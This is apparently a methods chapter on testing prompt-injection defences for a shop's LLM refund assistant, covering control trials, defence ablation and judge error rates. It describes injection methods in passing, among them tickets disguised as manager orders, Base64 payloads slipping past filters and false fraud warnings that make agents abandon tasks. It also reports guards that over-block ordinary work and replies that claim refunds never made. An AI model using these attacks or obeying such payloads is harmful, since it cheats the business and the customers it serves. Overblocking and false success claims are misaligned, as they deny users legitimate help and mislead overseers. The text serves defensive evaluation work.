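For the refund assistant, the suite would contain the stored attack variants, every ticket that has ever obtained an unapproved refund, and ordinary tickets from customers who are owed money. These ordinary tickets show whether a revision has reduced attacks only by making the assistant refuse everyone. If the suite has ten groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 40 per cent of harmless revisions would raise at least one, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the tester confirms each alarm with fresh trials at the same threshold, only about 2.5 per cent of harmless revisions would still be on hold. However, the second run may clear some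 revisions that did weaken the assistant, so it may be better to hold a revision after the first alarm in any group that covers large losses.

Abbas and colleagues recommend running a fresh set of cases alongside the stored one after each update. Like the held-out variants, the fresh cases show whether repairs work on tickets the shop's engineers haven't seen.

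## Control cases and what each one rules out

An unapproved refund that follows a poisoned ticket may not have been caused by the ticket's payload. The assistant might also skip the approval check on some ordinary tickets, and a tester who sends only attacks can't tell whether it does. The payload caused the refunds only if they are rarer without it when everything else is unchanged, and control cases provide this comparison.

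Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a careful reader of a finished transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers instead to return the agent to a saved point, change only the suspected cause, and run it again. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against indirect injection, applies similar reasoning to single tool calls. It defines an injection by what the text causes the agent to do, whatever its wording. It therefore tests whether the user's task would still justify the call if retrieved text could supply facts but not direct the agent.

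### Three refunds without the payload

Suppose the tester takes a ticket in which a customer complains about a late parcel and asks for a refund. The tester runs it 50 times as it stands and 50 times with the payload added. The assistant issues an unapproved refund in 3 of the ordinary trials and 11 of the attack trials, so the rates are 6 and 22 per cent and the difference is 16 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

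√(0.06 × 0.94/50 + 0.22 × 0.78/50) ≈ 0.068.

The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 3 to 29 points. It uses a normal approximation, which is rough when one group has only three refunds. Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways that 14 refunds can fall between two groups of 50, gives a p-value of 0.04. The payload probably raises the risk, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

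Without the ordinary trials, the tester would report 11 successful attacks in 50, although about three of those refunds would probably have gone out anyway. The tester would also miss a second fault, which may cost the shop more. If the shop receives 1,000 such complaints a month, the assistant would issue about 60 unapproved refunds to customers who never attacked it. A sound permission rule would stop both kinds of refund, whereas a filter that recognises the payload would at best reduce the rate on attack tickets from 22 to 6 per cent and would not stop the others.

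A single attack trial would be even more misleading. If the observed rates are the true ones, the tester would record "resisted" 78 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the tester would attribute the refund to the payload, although as many as a quarter of those refunds would have happened without it. Adding a single control trial hardly helps. In 73 per cent of such pairs, neither trial would produce a refund. In about 5 per cent, only the ordinary ticket would produce one, so the payload would appear to prevent refunds.

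Some outcomes can only be judged by comparison with an ordinary run. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) includes attacks that try to waste an agent's time and computing. It divides the tokens and time each attack uses by those of a harmless request on the same database, and counts the attack as successful if either ratio is above five. A ten-minute run might be normal on one database but the result of a serious attack on another.

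### Changing only one thing

The control trials must use the same request from the support worker as the attack trials. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with attacks that adapt to their target, grouped user tasks by how much they left to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a fixed attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases where the user let that content determine the action, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. For the two groups of more specific requests, it succeeded in 63.9 and 43.3 per cent. A tester who used an open request such as "deal with this ticket" for attacks and a specific one such as "summarise this complaint" for controls could mistake the effect of the request for that of the payload.

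Attack and control trials should also start from the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored copies of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Although a check showed the copies to be identical, a restored copy diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one, because the saved copy had left out the current position in the random number sequence. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The final result was the same every time and the experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such a fault would disturb a real agent. Starting attack and control trials from one restored copy keeps the comparison fair, but the tester needs to run both the copy and the original without any change to find out whether they behave alike.

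Comparing attack routes also requires knowing how many test cases used each one. In ActBench, a collection of agent attacks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but so did 84.6 per cent of all the test cases they could classify. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for this route as for others, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there was no clear difference between the routes. Similarly, if the shop's tester delivers most payloads in tickets, most successful attacks will probably come from tickets.

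### Inert text and plain requests

A payload adds length to the ticket as well as an instruction. The extra words might distract the model or put more text between the approval rule and the request. The tester can check this by replacing the payload with harmless text of the same length in the same position, such as the customer's account of a holiday. If that version also produces 10 or 11 unapproved refunds in 50 trials, the instruction added little, and a filter for hidden instructions would be the wrong fix.

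This control works like a placebo in medicine. Pakhomov and Nijkamp include length-matched text among the controls for an agent's history. But the tester can't assume that a harmless-looking change has no effect. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) added threatening words to the names of harmless tools in AgentDojo. When the attack didn't need the renamed tool, the attack success rate rose by 0.88 percentage points (interval −1.00 to 2.76), which shows no clear effect on security. Ordinary task completion, however, rose by 5.24 points on tasks that didn't use the renamed tool and fell by 5.36 on those that did. The paper treats these changes in task completion as suggestive.

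The tester can learn whether a payload's disguise matters by making the same request plainly. The ticket might read "please refund me without the approval check". If this works as often as a ticket disguised as a manager's order, the disguise adds nothing, and the assistant will skip the check for anyone who asks. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, uses this comparison in its list of prompt injection tests, where one sign of a successful direct attack is "behaviour that differs from the same request made plainly". The plain version needs as many attempts as the disguised one, because repetition alone made plain requests rival published jailbreaks in the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues.

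The support worker can also type the attacker's sentence into the assistant, so that only the source of the words changes. Source can matter a great deal. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, a model read identical false claims labelled either as its own thought or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the model openly corrected the claims differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the label. If the refund assistant obeys the worker but ignores the same sentence in a ticket, it distinguishes between the two sources to some extent. If it obeys neither, the tester should check that it can issue a refund at all.

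### With and without a defence

When an attack fails, the tester may credit a defence that did nothing. IMDA's starter kit describes testing a component either by running it alone or by removing it and seeing how the whole application's behaviour changes.

The kit uses removal to test system prompts. The tester runs the same cases with and without the prompt and compares how often the application discloses private data. If disclosures increase with the prompt in place, the prompt may need to be redesigned completely. If they fall only slightly, the kit suggests adding examples and fuller descriptions of what to protect. If the application starts refusing legitimate requests, the operator should make the wording less strict. Removing the refund assistant's whole prompt would also remove the description of its job, so removing only the sentence about approval would be a better control.

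The kit recommends testing filters in isolation. The tester collects the filter's mistakes from earlier tests and looks up the suspicion score for each. An attack that scored just below the blocking threshold calls for a different fix from one the filter didn't recognise at all. Isolated testing helps to improve the filter, but a removal test is needed to show whether the filter makes the application safer.

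A removal test needs an attack that works when the defence is off. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so all ten defences in their study looked excellent on that model, whatever they contributed. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), undefended GPT-4o mini had an attack success rate of 0 per cent on a selection of existing cases and 45 per cent on a newly generated set, so only the second set could reveal any benefit from a defence.

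AppSec Labs requires tests of whether encoding can get an instruction past a filter to start with "a payload already shown to work unfiltered". Suppose a plain refund ticket succeeds in 15 of 50 trials with the filter off and 2 of 50 with it on, while a Base64 version succeeds in 12 of 50 with the filter off and 11 of 50 with it on. The filter stops most of the plain tickets but misses the encoded ones. If the encoded version had never worked with the filter off, its failure with the filter on would not show whether the filter could stop it.

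Removing one defence at a time can also make a useful defence look useless. If the input filter and the permission rule would each stop the attack alone, removing only one won't change the result. The tester needs another set of trials with both off, on a copy of the application that can't pay out real money.

### A payload that should work

A test that finds no successful attacks may be unable to detect one. To rule this out, the tester builds a weak copy of the refund assistant, with no filter, no permission rule and no mention of approval in the system prompt. The tester then sends it a ticket that has caused an unapproved refund on this copy before. If the test reports no unapproved refund, something in the test is broken. For example, the test customer may have no order to refund, or the checking program may be reading the wrong payment table.

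The payload may also never reach the model. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) checked 63 pairings of a task with planted text and confirmed that the agent was exposed to the text in 51. A tester who skipped this check could have counted the other 12 as attacks the agent resisted.

This control needs few trials. If the known payload works 90 per cent of the time on the weak copy, it will fail three times in a row only once in 1,000 sets of three trials. Running three trials at the start of the session and three at the end also helps catch a fault that develops in between.

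Success on the weak copy shows that the test can detect an obvious failure, but not that the payload is a demanding test of the real assistant. Ma and colleagues found that a filter called PIGuard reduced the standard attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini to zero. That attack worked well without a defence, so it would have passed this control. When another model rewrote the payloads over six rounds, using only reports of which attempts had succeeded, the success rate against PIGuard rose to 28 per cent.

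### An assistant that fails at everything

An assistant that never completes a task will never issue an unapproved refund. To help testers avoid mistaking this failure for security, AgentDojo measures how often tasks are completed with and without an attack. It counts a task completed under attack only if there are no harmful side effects. The table gives results from Debenedetti and colleagues for four models from 2024.

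| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Command R+ had by far the lowest attack success rate, but it also failed about three-quarters of the ordinary tasks and may have been unable to complete many of the attacker's tasks too. The result for Claude 3 Opus is better evidence of resistance, because the model completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o and its attack success rate was less than a quarter of GPT-4o's.

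The same comparison helps to interpret an improvement. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time on AgentDojo's easiest tasks, but the model completed only 24.9 per cent of user tasks under attack. Further training cut attack success to 0.9 per cent and raised task completion to 31.8 per cent. Because the model completed more tasks after training, the drop in attack success can't be merely the result of it doing less work.

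Capable models can also look secure because they do nothing. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt. The transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the instructions left out details. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. The change makes it easier to test whether the model resists injections, but the result no longer describes an application that uses the default prompt.

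*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) measures task completion under attack against each model's own performance on the same tasks without an injection, because comparing models with each other would mix up ability and resistance. All five attacks it tested reduced task completion. One was designed to make the model return to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. On Llama 3.3 70B, this attack succeeded about as often as another attack, but task completion was 11.4 percentage points higher.

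Completing the user's task does not show that the attack failed. *SecPO* (2026) examined 140 successful attacks on its defended model and found that the agent had also completed the user's task in 75 of them. In one, the user asked a coding agent to repair a software environment. The agent repaired it but also followed an instruction in a project file to write and run a program that used weak cryptography.

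The tester should record both results for every attack trial on the refund assistant:

| | No unapproved refund | Unapproved refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint handled** | The assistant did its job and resisted the attack | The worker sees a finished job and may suspect nothing |
| **Complaint not handled** | A defence blocked the ticket, or the assistant failed | The attack displaced the worker's task |

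A shop would treat the two cells on the left as equally good if it looked only at the refund column, and the top two as equally good if it looked only at handled complaints.

### Harmless tickets that resemble attacks

Ordinary tickets may not reveal a defence that blocks too much, because few of them contain anything suspicious. The tester also needs harmless tickets that resemble attacks. A customer might write "ignore my last message, I've found the receipt", quote a scam email they received, or mention that a manager has already approved a refund. The assistant should handle all of these normally and still run the approval check.

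IMDA points to XSTest, a public collection with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. One of the safe prompts is a question about how to make someone explode with laughter. According to the kit, an application with a narrow purpose may rightly refuse such prompts because they are off-topic. The shop would therefore learn more from safe tickets about refunds and parcels that resemble unsafe ones.

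False alarms add up when an agent reads several texts per task. The detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested stops the agent if it flags any tool output. If such a detector has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless output, independently of the others, a task with ten harmless outputs has a 40 per cent chance of stopping early. *AgentDojo*'s results show a similar loss. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), the detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's completion of ordinary tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent.

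More recent measurements show similar trade-offs. *CT0* (2026) tested two model-based guards, S1 and S2, on 32 AgentDojo tasks and 64 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. The table includes some of these results and others from *AutoDojo* and *The Devil is in the Context*. DRIFT limits the agent to a planned series of actions, CaMeL restricts what untrusted data can influence, and PromptArmor uses a model to clean the incoming text.

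| Defence and setting | Attack success, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after | Attack present during tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 guard, *CT0* | 25% → 6% | 72% → 41% | no |
| S2 guard, *CT0* | 25% → 3% | 72% → 69% | no |
| CaMeL on GPT-4o mini, *The Devil is in the Context* | 45% → 5% | 70% → 32.5% | yes |
| PromptArmor on GPT-4o mini, *The Devil is in the Context* | 45% → 12.5% | 70% → 75% | yes |
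| Progent on Slack tasks, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | 58% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% | yes |
| DRIFT on Claude Haiku 4.5, Ma and colleagues | 0.3% → 0.3% | 70.2% → 45.6% | no |

The two guards in *CT0* allowed similar numbers of successful attacks, 4 and 2 out of 64, and the difference could easily be chance. But S1 reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 23 to 13, while S2 reduced it only to 22. A third guard, which matched fixed text patterns, blocked all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with it, compared with 42 without a guard.

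DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion by about 25 percentage points without reducing the success rate of an attack that hardly ever worked. DRIFT might still help against a stronger attack, but this comparison can't show that. Estimates of how much Progent lowers task completion differ between studies. Ma and colleagues found a loss of at most 7 percentage points without an attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Progent lowered completion of office tasks under attack from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent, although no attack on those tasks had succeeded without it.

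A defence can make an assistant more or less useful, depending on the model. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested two simple defences: repeating the user's request and putting markers around retrieved text. Both increased ordinary task completion by 10 to 13 per cent on two models and reduced it by 3 to 7 per cent on a third. A shop therefore can't rely on a published test of another model to tell how a defence will affect ordinary tasks on its own model.

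An attacker can also exploit excessive caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* planted false warnings in the material that agents read, to make them abandon legitimate tasks. Without the warnings, the three models completed 88 to 98 per cent of their tasks, so there were many successful tasks for the attack to disrupt. A ticket that falsely reports fraud could stop the refund assistant from paying customers who are owed money.

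### Controls on a small budget

Control trials use money that could pay for more attacks, but they need not cost much. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all of AgentDojo's attack cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, while the ordinary tasks cost $4, adding about 11 per cent to the bill.

Suppose the shop can run 100 trials. If all 100 are attacks and 22 per cent succeed, the margin of error on that rate is about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for 50 attacks. But the extra precision doesn't help separate the payload's effect from the assistant's ordinary faults. With 50 attack trials and 50 ordinary ones, the tester can estimate the difference to within about 13 points. The most precise split for these rates is 64 attacks and 36 ordinary trials, but it narrows the margin by less than half a point.

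One set of ordinary trials can serve several payloads if they all use the same underlying tickets. A common rule in experimental design is to give the shared control group √g times as many trials as each of the g groups compared with it. With four payloads and 50 trials of each, the tester would run 100 ordinary trials instead of 200 (50 for each payload).

The tester can run fewer ordinary trials when the harmful outcome is unlikely to happen by accident. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) attributes an action to the attack only if its details match the attacker's goal, such as an email to the attacker's address. An outside email that the user asked for doesn't count. This method needs a goal with a recognisable target, which the refund attack lacks because the customer receives the money with or without a payload. The tester could create one by having the payload demand an odd amount,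 say £43.17. A refund of exactly that amount would almost certainly come from the payload, but the tester might miss cases where the payload led the assistant to refund a different amount.

For the refund assistant, a reasonable division of 100 trials would be:

| Case | Trials |
|---|---|
| Attack tickets | 50 |
| The same tickets without the payload | 30 |
| Harmless lookalikes, each different | 14 |
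| Known payload on the weak copy | 6 |

At the rates in the example, this gives a margin of about 14 percentage points on the difference between attack and ordinary tickets. The 14 lookalikes can reveal only severe over-blocking, because even if the assistant handles all of them properly, it could still be blocking up to 19 per cent of such tickets.

The other controls can wait until the first results are in. If attacks succeed, testing the plain request shows whether the disguise matters, and inert text is worth testing when the payload is long. If none succeeds, the tester should next run the same payloads with the defences off, to see whether the attacks were too weak to test the defences. A shop that only wants to know whether unapproved refunds can happen may need none of these controls, because one confirmed case is enough reason to add the permission rule, whatever caused it.

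## Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded

Rules, models and people all sometimes misjudge whether an attack succeeded, so even a confirmed success may be wrong. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every verdict is correct. When an attack rarely works, failures misjudged as successes can outnumber real successes.

### Rules, models and people

A fixed rule is code that searches the reply for particular text. Many jailbreak tests use a list of refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a success. Such a rule takes almost no computation and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it ignores meaning, so it counts a refusal in unusual words as a success and a reply that apologises and then obeys the attacker as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a jailbreak that scored zero on every model under a phrase-matching rule and as much as 43 per cent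 on GPT models under another judge.

A model judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but superficial features can sway it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. Classifiers, models trained only to sort text into categories, can make even cruder mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

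Human judges are slower and more expensive than automated ones, and they can judge only what they know about. While labelling replies, Wan and colleagues noticed that a programmer can tell whether malicious code would run but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

A reply that invents a success can fool all three kinds of judge. For example, the refund assistant might write "I have refunded £60 without waiting for approval" but never make the refund call. A rule that searches for "refunded", a model and a person would all record a success if they saw only the reply. Catching the error would require checking the payment system. Invented content also causes false successes in jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks which add nonsense strings to a request produce more invented content than attacks in plain language, and so benefit more from the judge's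 mistakes.

### From a 5 per cent attack to a 12 per cent report

Two numbers describe how often a judge errs. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the attack really succeeds in a share α of the replies, the judge correctly counts TPR·α of all replies and wrongly counts FPR·(1 − α) of them. The expected reported rate is the sum:

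R = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Take an attack that works 5 per cent of the time and a judge with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 8 per cent. On average, 1,000 replies would divide like this:

| | Counted as success | Counted as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Real failure** | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| **Total** | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

The judge classifies 92 per cent of the replies correctly, but the tester still reports a success rate of 12.1 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent. Of the 121 counted successes, 76 (about 63 per cent) are false. Failures outnumber real successes by 19 to one, so even a small error rate among the failures produces more false successes than there are real ones.

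With this judge, an assistant that never issued an unapproved refund would still have a reported attack success rate of 8 per cent. Repairs would also look less effective than they are. If the shop cut the true rate from 5 to 1 per cent, the reported rate would fall only from 12.1 to 8.8 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 44 per cent here, and understates it when the true rate is higher.

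Repeated attempts increase the chance of counting a false success. If a judge wrongly passes about 8 per cent of failed attempts and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts have a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one false success, which would raise an any-of-10 success rate. Schwinn and colleagues found evidence of this problem in an audit of 6,642 replies from five attacks on four open models. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints 78 per cent beside that count, apparently because two figures were swapped.) One of the attacks, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed.

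The same audit tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and their accuracy was close to chance. Their accuracy may be higher in an ordinary test, because the audit left out every reply that StrongREJECT had rated safe. Those would have included most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

A judge can also make two equally secure systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack works half the time on both systems and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet the reported success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge labels 76 per cent of successful attacks and 16 per cent of failed ones as successes on the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based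 judge put an attack's success rate at 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64 and 36 per cent.

### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (0.121 − 0.08)/(0.90 − 0.08) gives back 5 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, which have the same problem when the condition is rare.

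The correction fails when TPR and FPR are equal, because it then divides by zero. For example, a judge that marks half of all replies as successes at random gives a measured rate of 50 per cent whatever the true rate is, so the true rate cannot be recovered from its results. When TPR and FPR are close but not equal, dividing by the small difference between them magnifies any error in R, TPR or FPR.

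The correction can also fail with a fairly good judge if the false positive rate (FPR) is uncertain. Suppose the tester estimated an FPR of 8 per cent because the judge counted eight of 100 labelled failures as successes. The true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. At 4 per cent, the corrected success rate is about 9 per cent. At 15 per cent, it is negative, which is impossible for a true success rate. A negative result may mean that the FPR estimate is too high for these replies, or that chance made the reported rate unusually low. Rounding it up to zero and reporting that the application is secure would hide that uncertainty.

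### The same replies under different judges

In *When Scanners Lie* (March 2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a widely used open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each category of attack. They ran 25 categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5-mini and collected about 23,000 replies. Garak's own judges, 82 per cent of which are fixed rules, scored the replies, and then Grok 4.1 scored them again.

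The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one category, Misleading, they differed on 97 per cent. Both sets covered the same replies, so the models' behaviour can't explain the differences.

To find out which verdicts were better, Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the replies in the 22 categories again. Grok agreed with it 89 per cent of the time and Garak's judges 72 per cent. But Garak's judges did better in four categories, including Leak Replay, which tests whether a model repeats text it has memorised, so comparing strings works well. Replacing Garak's judges in 17 categories gave slightly better agreement than replacing all of them.

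The paper concludes that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. It bases this margin on how often two judges, Grok and GPT-5.2, disagreed, not on the difference between two measured success rates. If two judges disagree on a third of replies, their success rates can differ by at most 33 points, and by less if some disagreements cancel out, so the margin is a worst case for these two judges.

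The reference judge, GPT-5.2, is also a model, so "89 per cent accurate" means 89 per cent in agreement with GPT-5.2. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies to check it, and GPT-5.2 matched 93 per cent of the labels. It counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four real successes, which overstated the success rate in that sample by 3 points. In several of the false successes, the reply had only partly decoded an encoded payload. The check reasonably supports the finding that Garak's rules often err, but an average of eight labelled replies per category is too few to establish the accuracy in any one category.

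Adding more judges may not help much. A majority vote of Grok, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed with the reference slightly less often than Grok alone. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often make the same mistakes, so when three of their judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth usually was too. Disagreement between judges is still an easy way to find replies that a person should read, but judges can also agree on a wrong verdict.

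### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Some errors come from randomness in a model judge, which may give different verdicts on the same reply. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request to another, the rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. Rates didn't fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop doesn't show that the attacks were unreliable. The experiment covered 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, drawn from four jailbreak attacks, five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

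Requiring ten verdicts changes both of a judge's error rates. If each verdict is an independent draw, a judge with a TPR of 90 per cent counts a real success ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). An FPR of 8 per cent falls to practically nothing. The rule thus removes almost all the false successes along with about two-thirds of the real ones, a poor exchange for a shop that wants to know about every unapproved refund. The paper's largest effect fits this pattern. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ten-verdict rate for an attack called Crescendo from 86 to 32 per cent. (The paper's introduction describes the same 54 points as an inflation of the single-verdict rate, which its results don't show.)

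Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes its labels more consistent but not more accurate, because a judge that mislabels a reply will repeat the error each time. It would still reduce the kind of inconsistency Larsen found, where one judge gave identical replies different labels.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the test set was tiny. The main text describes ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate for a single run by 10 percentage points. An appendix gives the number as 1,000, but the rates in the main text are all multiples of 2 per cent, which fits five runs of ten prompts. The finding that the fall disappeared at temperature zero is more reliable because it held in every combination.

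### Compliance or consequence

Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of success. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

They then applied eight judges from those papers to the same replies, which came from sending 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B under GCG and under an attack that disables refusal inside the model. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 GCG replies and found 48 successes, or 4.6 per cent. The table shows how well four of the judges matched those labels.

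| Judge | Real successes counted (TPR) | Failures counted (FPR) | Reported rate | False share of counted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 992 (2.7%) | 6.5% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 of 992 (2.0%) | 6.3% | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 6 of 992 (0.6%) | 3.2% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) | 5.6% | 78% |

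OpenAI Moderation's reported rate is closest to 4.6 per cent, but it missed most of the real successes, and most of the successes it counted were false. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a judge classifies individual attacks correctly.

Judges also differed on which model was easier to attack. The human labels gave success rates of 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 for Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The HarmBench classifier reported 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation reported 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals. Only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Larger differences were consistent across judges. All eight rated the attack that disables refusal 58 to 91 points above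 GCG.

Some of these disagreements are errors, but others arise because the judges use different criteria. A list of refusal phrases tests only whether the model declined, while other judges check whether it did what was requested, or whether the result could hurt anyone. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. The success rate also depends on the cut-off on a scoring scale. With the same scores of 1 to 5, it was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent when only 5 did.

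The human labels depend on one person's reading and on a rule Wan and colleagues wrote for the purpose. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted as a successful attack if it supplied steps, even ones that wouldn't work. For fake news, the reply had to be capable of causing harm. A stricter or looser rule would change every TPR and FPR in the table.

The shop has to make the same kind of decision before its tester labels any results, because the model may comply with an attack by attempting a refund that the permission rule then blocks. A single count that mixes attempted and completed refunds would be hard to interpret.

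### Calibrating a judge on labelled replies

To calibrate a judge, the tester has people label a sample of replies and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The people work from a written definition of success, without seeing the verdicts, and settle disagreements among themselves. The tester then calculates the true positive rate from the replies they labelled as successes and the false positive rate from those they labelled as failures. These rates apply only to the judge model, prompt, cut-off and temperature used in the calibration.

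If the judge scores n replies, and people label m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[R(1 − R)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with minor adjustments for small samples. Having the judge score more replies shrinks only the first term. In the refund example, a random sample of 200 replies would contain about 10 successes and 190 failures. With those labels, the margin of error on the corrected rate is about 4.6 percentage points, however many replies the judge scores. If the tester ignored the judge and counted the successes among the 200 labels, the margin would be about 3 points.

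Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive a formula for when a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and the judge has a true positive rate of 90 per cent, its false positive rate must be below about 3.5 per cent to save labels. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions, only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings saved labels, and none did on questions with images. Lee and colleagues found no saving with seven judges of chatbot replies, but did find a saving on an easier set. None of these experiments involved attacks, but they suggest that a tester should do this calculation before calibrating a judge.

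A judge that reports too many false successes can still help testers choose which replies people should check. Choi and colleagues group answers by the model's stated confidence, have people check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The estimate doesn't depend on the model's confidence being accurate. A tester can group replies by the judge's verdicts in the same way. Of the 1,000 replies in the example, people could label all 121 counted successes and a random 79 of the other 879. They would confirm 45 successes in the first group and most likely find none in the sample from the second. In that case, the true rate for these replies would be at least 4.5 per cent and, at 95 per cent confidence, below 8 per cent. This takes the same 200 labels and also gives the shop a list of 45 confirmed failures to fix.

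Calibrating the judge may still be worthwhile for a test that the shop reruns often. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the result. If the shop tolerates a true attack success rate of 1 per cent, the equivalent reported rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR) × 0.01, or 8.8 per cent with this judge. The tester still has to allow for uncertainty in both error rates, so a reported 8.7 per cent wouldn't be a convincing pass.

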